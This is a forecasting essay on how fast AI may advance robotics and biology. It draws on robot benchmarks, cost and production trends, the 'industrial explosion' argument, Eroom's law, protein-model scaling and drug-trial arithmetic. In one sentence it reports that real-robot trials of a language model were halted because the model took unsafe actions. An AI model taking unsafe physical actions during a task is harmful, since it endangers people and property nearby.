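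OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then did far better than earlier language models. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that it beat all 40 published robot-control systems on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that other frontier language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. When Nie and colleagues gave Astra a few demonstrations and tools for measuring positions, avoiding collisions and controlling movement, it completed 99.9% of LIBERO tasks without further training. The tools make this result hard to compare with the earlier 5.5%. Still, a forecaster extrapolating from the record of earlier language models would probably have missed the jump on RoboDojo.

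The results on physical robots are less impressive. Researchers had to halt Astra's real-robot trials because of unsafe actions. Language models are also too slow for some robots. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while language models produce one every few seconds even without reasoning. An arm bolted to a table can wait for the next command, but a walking humanoid would fall over. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) concludes that robots still need fast, precise controllers trained in advance.

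Language models could also spread skills to more robots without improving the best ones. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) notes that dedicated systems still perform much better than language models, but that a software update could let a language model operate any robot with an internet connection. Existing robots could then gain new abilities without new hardware.

The evidence so far favours splitting a robot's skill into parts. Recognising objects and planning a task may improve as language models do, while balance and precise contact still depend more on data from robots. A task that needs all of these will improve only as fast as the skill that improves most slowly.

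### A two-minute horizon for making coffee

Forecasts for household work depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. One possible starting point is METR's two-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee. The figure matches an estimate in the comments on *Can Claude teach me to make coffee?*, in which Claude instructed a man, rather than a robot, using photographs he took of his London flat.

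The commenter counted three mistakes that required human help and guessed that an experienced person would take seven minutes. That is one failure every 2.3 minutes of human work, which gives a 50% horizon of 1.6 minutes using the same formula as for Tesla's driving software.

Going from two minutes to an eight-hour working day takes 7.9 doublings. The next table starts in September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and uses three doubling times from METR's comparison of domains.

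| Trend to borrow | Doubling time | Time to reach eight hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software since 2024 | 4 months | 2.6 years | spring 2028 |
| Software since 2019 | 7 months | 4.6 years | spring 2030 |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | 20 months | 13 years | late 2038 |

The starting point affects the wait much less than the choice of trend does. The commenter's 95% interval for the horizon runs from 33 seconds to eight minutes. At seven months per doubling, the wait is 5.7 years from the low end and 3.4 years from the high end. The choice of trend changes the wait by more than ten years, and none of the three trends includes any data on coffee.

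A growth rate also can't be measured from a single result, and this one may not be typical. In another commenter's smaller, tidier flat, Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes. GPT-5.5 guided someone through making a cup of coffee in six minutes, yet the newer Claude Fable 5 failed badly in a different test. These differences could come from the kitchens as well as the models. People did all the grasping and pouring, which a robot would have to do itself, so the tests measured only how well the models could see and plan.

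### What robots cost

Records of hardware costs go back further than records of robot skill, but the longer records are for hardware other than robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, found no trustworthy experience curve for robots and collected figures from other sectors. The next table converts some of these figures into learning rates, and its last column shows how much cumulative production would have to grow to cut the cost of a humanoid robot from $100,000 to $12,500.

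| Source of the figure | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Growth in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | 8 times |
| Slowest hardware industry | 2.5 | 24% | 180 times |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 512 times |
| Slowest chemical industry | 10 | 7% | a billion times |

ARK Invest, an investment firm, doesn't publish its raw data. The figure for the whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort instead of units produced, so it isn't an ordinary learning rate. Forethought also takes a figure of 0.2 doublings for Moore's law from Bloom and colleagues' paper, which would mean a learning rate of 97%. Lafond and colleagues estimated 44% for transistors, using production data.

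Other hardware industries are the most natural comparison for robots. In those industries, costs halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production, so the humanoid would reach $12,500 after production had grown between eightfold and 180-fold. How long that takes depends on how quickly factories can expand.

### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 and its recent growth:

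| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots, which already do useful work, is more reliable.

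If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would jump and past trends would be a poor guide. The researchers therefore looked at earlier surges in demand for complex goods:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
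| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times |

In the cases judged most comparable, the annual growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar surge would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, with output doubling every five to seven months. Across the whole table, the factor ranges from 1.2 for drones to nearly 5 for rubber, so the forecast depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. Governments redirected whole industries during the Second World War, which may not happen for robots, but machines that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract far more investment than tanks did.

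If demand surges at the end of 2027, these cases imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. An estimate based on factories and parts is lower. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if all of them were used that way. A second type of reducer gives the same limit. At the current doubling time, humanoid output would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

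Reducer suppliers can expand production because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip manufacturing. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More dexterous hands would lower these humanoid estimates because they could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

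### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help make more robots. Forethought argues that this feedback could eventually produce an "industrial explosion", in which the number of robots doubles within weeks or even days.

In Forethought's first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. More productive workers contribute roughly a factor of two, better-run firms a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can run every step of making more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that can build almost anything.

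Forethought makes two rough estimates of how quickly robots could multiply at the start of the second stage. The first is based on American manufacturers, which produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year. At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in two years, or perhaps in one or less if AI ran the factories better. The second starts from a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly would raise the doubling time to about a year. The note isn't entirely consistent, since it gives "a few years" elsewhere. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

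This growth accelerates if robots follow a learning curve, because each doubling of the robot population makes robots cheaper and the next doubling faster. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many doublings would take one year divided by the learning rate, which is two years at a learning rate of 50%, 4.8 years at 21% and 14.3 years at 7%. Forethought expects physical limits to stop the acceleration before then. It uses animals with brains as a guide to the maximum speed. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

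This argument extends learning curves far beyond the data behind them. Forethought's calculation goes from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion, or about 30 doublings. It also assumes that production causes costs to fall. In the wartime data, experience accounted for only about half of the decline in costs, and a lower learning rate would delay the explosion.

Forethought acknowledges that factories, machines or infrastructure could become a bottleneck if they have a worse learning curve than robots. Reducers are already a small example of this. Forethought's calculation of how fast growth would accelerate also leaves out shortages of raw materials.

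Sceptics think even the early expansion would take much longer. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that deploying a technology widely is far harder than getting it to work for a few dozen customers. His example is Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

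Denain and Rivière's figures are somewhat more optimistic, but don't imply an explosion by 2030. At 10 million humanoids a year, the top of their plausible range, making 100 million would take a decade. Reaching that number much sooner would require output to keep growing quickly after 2030, which is when robots that build factories could start to matter. Even then, if a new factory takes some minimum time to build, growth can be very fast but can't accelerate without limit.

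## Biology: which past technologies to compare it with

Some steps in biology also take a minimum amount of time, such as growing cells and following patients through a trial. Biology has longer records of past progress than robotics, but they show opposite trends. The cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of computing, while drug companies got fewer new medicines over time for each dollar of research. The accuracy of protein structure predictions improved slowly for years and then jumped.

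| Record | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | cost of sequencing one human genome | from $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022 |
| Eroom's law | new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation | 80 to 100 times fewer in 2010 than in 1950 |
| CASP contests | accuracy of the best predictions for the hardest proteins, out of 100 | from about 40 in 2016 to 87 in 2020 |

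### The price of a genome

NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. The first and last figures in the table come from this series, as given by DataHub. If the cost of sequencing a genome had halved every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, it would still have been about $65,000 in 2022.

Much of that lead came from one change in technology. Sequencing a genome cost about $7.1 million in October 2007 and about $340,000 a year later, after the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes this as a decade of cost reduction in one year.

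The cost of sequencing a genome later fell more slowly. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) puts it at $1,500 in 2016, so it halved about every 11 months from 2001 to 2016, but only about every four years from 2016 to 2022. Farmer and Lafond had found that sequencing costs fell 57% a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from 2016 would have predicted a cost of less than $10 in 2022, less than a fiftieth of the actual cost.

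These figures may overstate the slowdown. DataHub reports that a year later Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, reached a price of $200, though this may not cover the same costs. Even so, the record looks more like one steep S-curve on top of a slower trend than like a single exponential.

### Drugs per dollar

The number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, even though many drug research tools became far more efficient over the same period. Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, and his colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law" ("Moore" backwards) in 2012.

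The series counts approvals, so a cure for a common disease counts the same as a slight improvement on an existing pill. It also divides by all research spending, including spending on drugs that failed. It therefore measures the whole process from idea to approved medicine, while sequencing costs cover only one tool. Sequencing became much cheaper, but that evidently didn't make the whole process cheaper.

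One popular explanation is that companies have already found the easy drugs. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a later paper that Scannell co-wrote, argues that this explanation is nearly circular, because its supporters judge how easy a drug was to find by how little the research cost. Existing drugs make new ones less valuable, since a new medicine has to beat a cheap old one, but that doesn't make the new one harder to discover.

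The paper proposes that the laboratory tests used to choose drugs became worse at predicting what happens in patients because researchers found drugs for the diseases that had good tests, then moved on to diseases that didn't. In the paper's model, raising the correlation between test results and patients' outcomes by 0.1 can be more useful than screening ten or even 100 times as many compounds. If this is right, AI will help much more by improving the choice of drugs than by producing more candidates.

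The evidence on whether Eroom's law has ended is mixed. *The endless frontier?* (2020) made the optimistic case, citing rising approvals and cancer trials that use biological markers to select patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analysed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023. It found that productivity had stabilised recently, but that a new drug still cost more than $3.5 billion, or fewer than 0.3 drugs per billion dollars.

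Financial returns have improved more clearly. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the expected return on drug companies' research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. However, the return depends on prices and sales as well as the number of drugs, and a few weight-loss and diabetes drugs account for the improvement. Deloitte calculates that without them, the return fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025.

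The newest figures, from Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), show that research spending rose 45% over five years while the number of new drugs entering development fell 32%, so each dollar brought in about half as many candidates. Companies may have become more selective, which would be good news if more of the candidates succeed. The decline in research productivity seems to have slowed since 2010, but there is no evidence yet of a lasting reversal.

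### The jump in protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the CASP contests, held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a team places close to their true positions.

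On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 59 in 2018, and a redesigned version, AlphaFold2, scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold2's median across all proteins was 92.4, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, later progress has to be measured on harder problems.

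AlphaFold had advantages that most problems in biology lack. Scientists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public database, and CASP provided a fair test that was quick to score. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes the US National Academies' judgement that, apart from genetic sequences and structures, life science data are fragmented and good training data are scarce. CASP is therefore a reasonable reference class for problems with plenty of standardised data, but a poor one for predicting drug safety.

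### Do biological models improve with computation?

Protein language models learn by predicting missing pieces of amino-acid sequences, much as ordinary language models do with text. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained a family called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the models' accuracy at predicting which parts of a protein touch each other rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation (R² of 0.99). The gains continued up to the largest model, which has six billion parameters. The previous family, ESM2, had levelled off, probably in part because it was trained on one fifty-sixth as many sequences.

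Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that small training runs correctly predicted how well the larger models would do, which is better evidence for the trend than a close fit to existing results.

*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) found a similar trend for a harder problem, predicting how an antibody attaches to its target. Across six models, success rose smoothly with training computation, but with diminishing returns. The models came from several developers who used different designs and data, and those differences may explain part of the improvement.

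*dnaHNet* (2026) reports that prediction error in genome models, which learn from DNA, falls as a power law with computation. The exponent is 0.06 for the paper's own design and 0.04 for an older one. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts error by about 13% for the paper's design and about 9% for the older one.

Predicting the effects of mutations follows a different pattern. Researchers change a protein one amino acid at a time, measure how well each version works, and check whether a model ranks the versions correctly. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, report that performance declines beyond a certain size in three model families:

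| Family | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

The decline occurs because these models score a mutation by comparing the probability of the mutated protein with that of the natural one. A very small model gives every amino acid about the same probability, so all mutations look harmless, while a very large one gives the natural sequence nearly all the probability, so almost all mutations look harmful. On PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer, a model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The smallest and largest ESM2 models were both below 0.3.

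So the larger models became better at their training task but worse at the one biologists wanted. As in robotics, lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better results. In a review of recent work, arogozhnikov (2026) notes that the best methods for mutations combine related sequences with structural data, and that even simple versions of these methods outperform models with billions of parameters. The review recommends collecting a large, varied set of laboratory measurements instead.

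Some direct evidence for that advice comes from *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025), which compared 14 versions of one model, each trained on the protein sequences known in a different year from 2011 to 2024. More sequences didn't reliably improve performance, which fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. The best average correlation was only 0.38. Adding laboratory measurements for 10% of the mutations raised it to 0.52, and adding them for 80% raised it to about 0.675.

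Those last two figures are probably too optimistic, because the test could include different mutations at positions the model had already seen. When Spinner and colleagues kept the training and test positions separate, more measurements still helped, but more sequences still made no consistent difference. Progress on this task may therefore depend on how fast laboratories can measure proteins.

The computation used for biology models has also grown less than that used for language models in recent years. Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI found that developers scaled up biology models rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Some of the slower progress could therefore reflect lower investment rather than a limit on what computation can do.

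### AI in laboratories and trials

Better predictions save time only if they replace experiments. Biohub used its models to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days, and 36–88% of the small designs and 15–29% of the antibody-like ones worked in the laboratory. Biohub compares the search time with the three to four years usually needed to develop such a candidate, but those years include work that a computer search doesn't replace. Several of the targets were also well understood and already had approved drugs.

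Automated laboratories can speed up experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, the system had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% from the previous best. This problem suits automation unusually well because a machine can run many reactions at once and measure the results within hours, whereas a study of ageing in mice takes much longer.

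Hands-on work has benefited less. In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and gains might be larger for experts or with newer models.

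Few drugs designed with AI have gone far enough in clinical trials to judge. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, and four of ten succeeded in Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works. The Phase I success rate is better than the industry average, while the Phase II rate is about average. With only ten drugs in Phase II, the true rate there could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

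Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, has spent longer in human testing than in discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule, and chose its candidate in early 2021 after about 18 months. It published Phase II results in 2025. In that trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. The drug still needed larger trials after that.

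### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), Epoch AI extended the trends on several biology benchmarks. It expects AI to solve PoseBusters, a test of predicting how a small molecule fits onto a protein, within a few years, and ProtocolQA, which asks questions about laboratory procedures, by 2030. It expects predicting whether any two proteins interact to take longer, and is less certain about the date.

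*AI in 2030* also warned that benchmarks can overstate what AI can do. Methods for predicting which small molecules bind to a protein barely beat chance on one test designed to resemble real drug discovery.

Results since then are consistent with quick but uneven progress. On FoldBench's antibody problems, AlphaFold3 had succeeded 47% of the time. ESMFold2, which Biohub released in May 2026, reached 53%, and OpenDDE, an open-source engine released in July, reached 70%. The developers tested their models differently, so the gaps are approximate. Epoch AI didn't extrapolate this benchmark, so the results can't confirm its projected dates. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) described progress in biological AI tools that spring as "steady, incremental".

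OpenDDE's results also suggest that selecting the correct answer is a bottleneck. When the model made hundreds of attempts at each FoldBench problem, at least one attempt was correct for more than 90% of the problems, but the model often failed to identify it. In those cases, finding the correct answer may take a laboratory experiment.

Epoch AI expects few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. Trials and approval typically take about eight years, so most drugs that reach patients in 2030 were already in trials when it made the forecast. It does expect AI to significantly affect early research by 2030.

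### The case for a compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case for much faster progress in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI could speed up progress in biology and medicine about tenfold, so that the next 50 to 100 years of advances would take five to ten years.

He starts from the claim that a small number of discoveries, such as cheap sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most of the progress. Small groups of talented researchers often make these discoveries, sometimes decades after the necessary facts were known. If the delay came from a lack of insight, millions of AI researchers who design experiments and direct human and robotic assistants could make such discoveries much faster.

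Amodei accepts that experiments take time and that some must be done in sequence, so he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. He also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects that are hard to detect. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about nine months after large-scale efforts began, partly because the vaccines worked so well.

The opposing argument is that more intelligence wouldn't speed up biology's slowest steps. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Regulators require evidence from patients because laboratory results are often misleading. Eroom's law supports this argument, since decades of better tools and growing knowledge didn't produce more drugs per dollar.

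But the improvements in those decades were mostly in the speed and price of research tools. Amodei's argument is about improving the choice of what to test, which *When Quality Beats Quantity* identifies as the main weakness. The disagreement depends on whether AI can predict what will happen in patients, and ten Phase II results are too few to tell. The procedure for new domains recommends looking for a class that shares the slowest step, so a forecaster following it would use past drug trials for approvals and faster-moving technologies for early research.

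### A worked drug pipeline

Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and that trials and approval take eight. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to:

4/10 + 8 = 8.4 years

That is a 30% reduction. Even instant discovery would leave eight years of trials. Trials may take longer, since Evaluate's *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)* gives an average of 9.3 years from Phase I to approval for 2016 to 2025.

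The speed-up saves more time if we count from the first research on a drug target. *AI in 2030* cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the first research on a new kind of target and the first trials. With 28 years of research instead of four, the same speed-up cuts the total from 36 years to 10.8. AI could therefore bring new kinds of treatment forward by decades, while saving only a few years on a drug for a familiar target.

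None of these totals counts the drugs that fail. About half of all candidates fail in each of the three phases, so only one in eight is approved. Suppose that a company works on one candidate at a time and starts again after each failure. Let the phases last 1.5, 2.5 and 3 years, followed by a year of review that always ends in approval. If p is the success rate in each phase and d is the discovery time, the average wait for an approved drug is:

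(d + 1.5 + 2.5·p + 3·p² + p³) / p³

The top line is the average length of one attempt, and p³ is the chance that it succeeds.

| Success rate per phase | Share of candidates approved | Trials per approved drug | Average wait, four-year discovery | Average wait, discovery ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 14 | 61 years | 32 years |
| 70% | 34% | 6.4 | 26 years | 16 years |
| 90% | 73% | 3.7 | 15 years | 10 years |

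Raising the success rate from 50% to 70% shortens the wait more than making discovery ten times faster. Doing both cuts the wait by almost three quarters.

In practice, companies test many candidates at once, so patients don't wait 61 years. With enough candidates in parallel, the first approved drug arrives after 12 years, or 8.4 with faster discovery, whatever the success rate. To have a 90% chance of at least one approval, companies need 18 candidates if each phase has a 50% success rate, six if it's 70% and two if it's 90%.

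Fewer failures also make each drug cheaper to develop. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75% of the cost of developing a drug to failures. Eliminating all of them would cut that cost to a quarter, which would undo about 18 years of Eroom's law.

The eight years of trials also don't limit how many drugs can be in trials at once. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, approvals could rise tenfold about eight years later. That would require ten times as many trials, and hospitals, trial staff and suitable patients might run short. Raising the success rate to 70% per phase would help with this too, because the same number of trials would produce more than twice as many approved drugs.

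For a single drug to arrive ten times sooner, however, the trials would have to get shorter. If discovery took 0.4 years, cutting the total from 12 years to 1.2 would leave less than ten months for trials and approval. The COVID-19 vaccines were about that fast, but infections were so common that researchers could see within months whether the vaccines worked, and governments paid for factories before the results were known. A drug meant to delay Alzheimer's disease by several years would take much longer to test, unless researchers found an early sign in patients that reliably predicted the later benefit.
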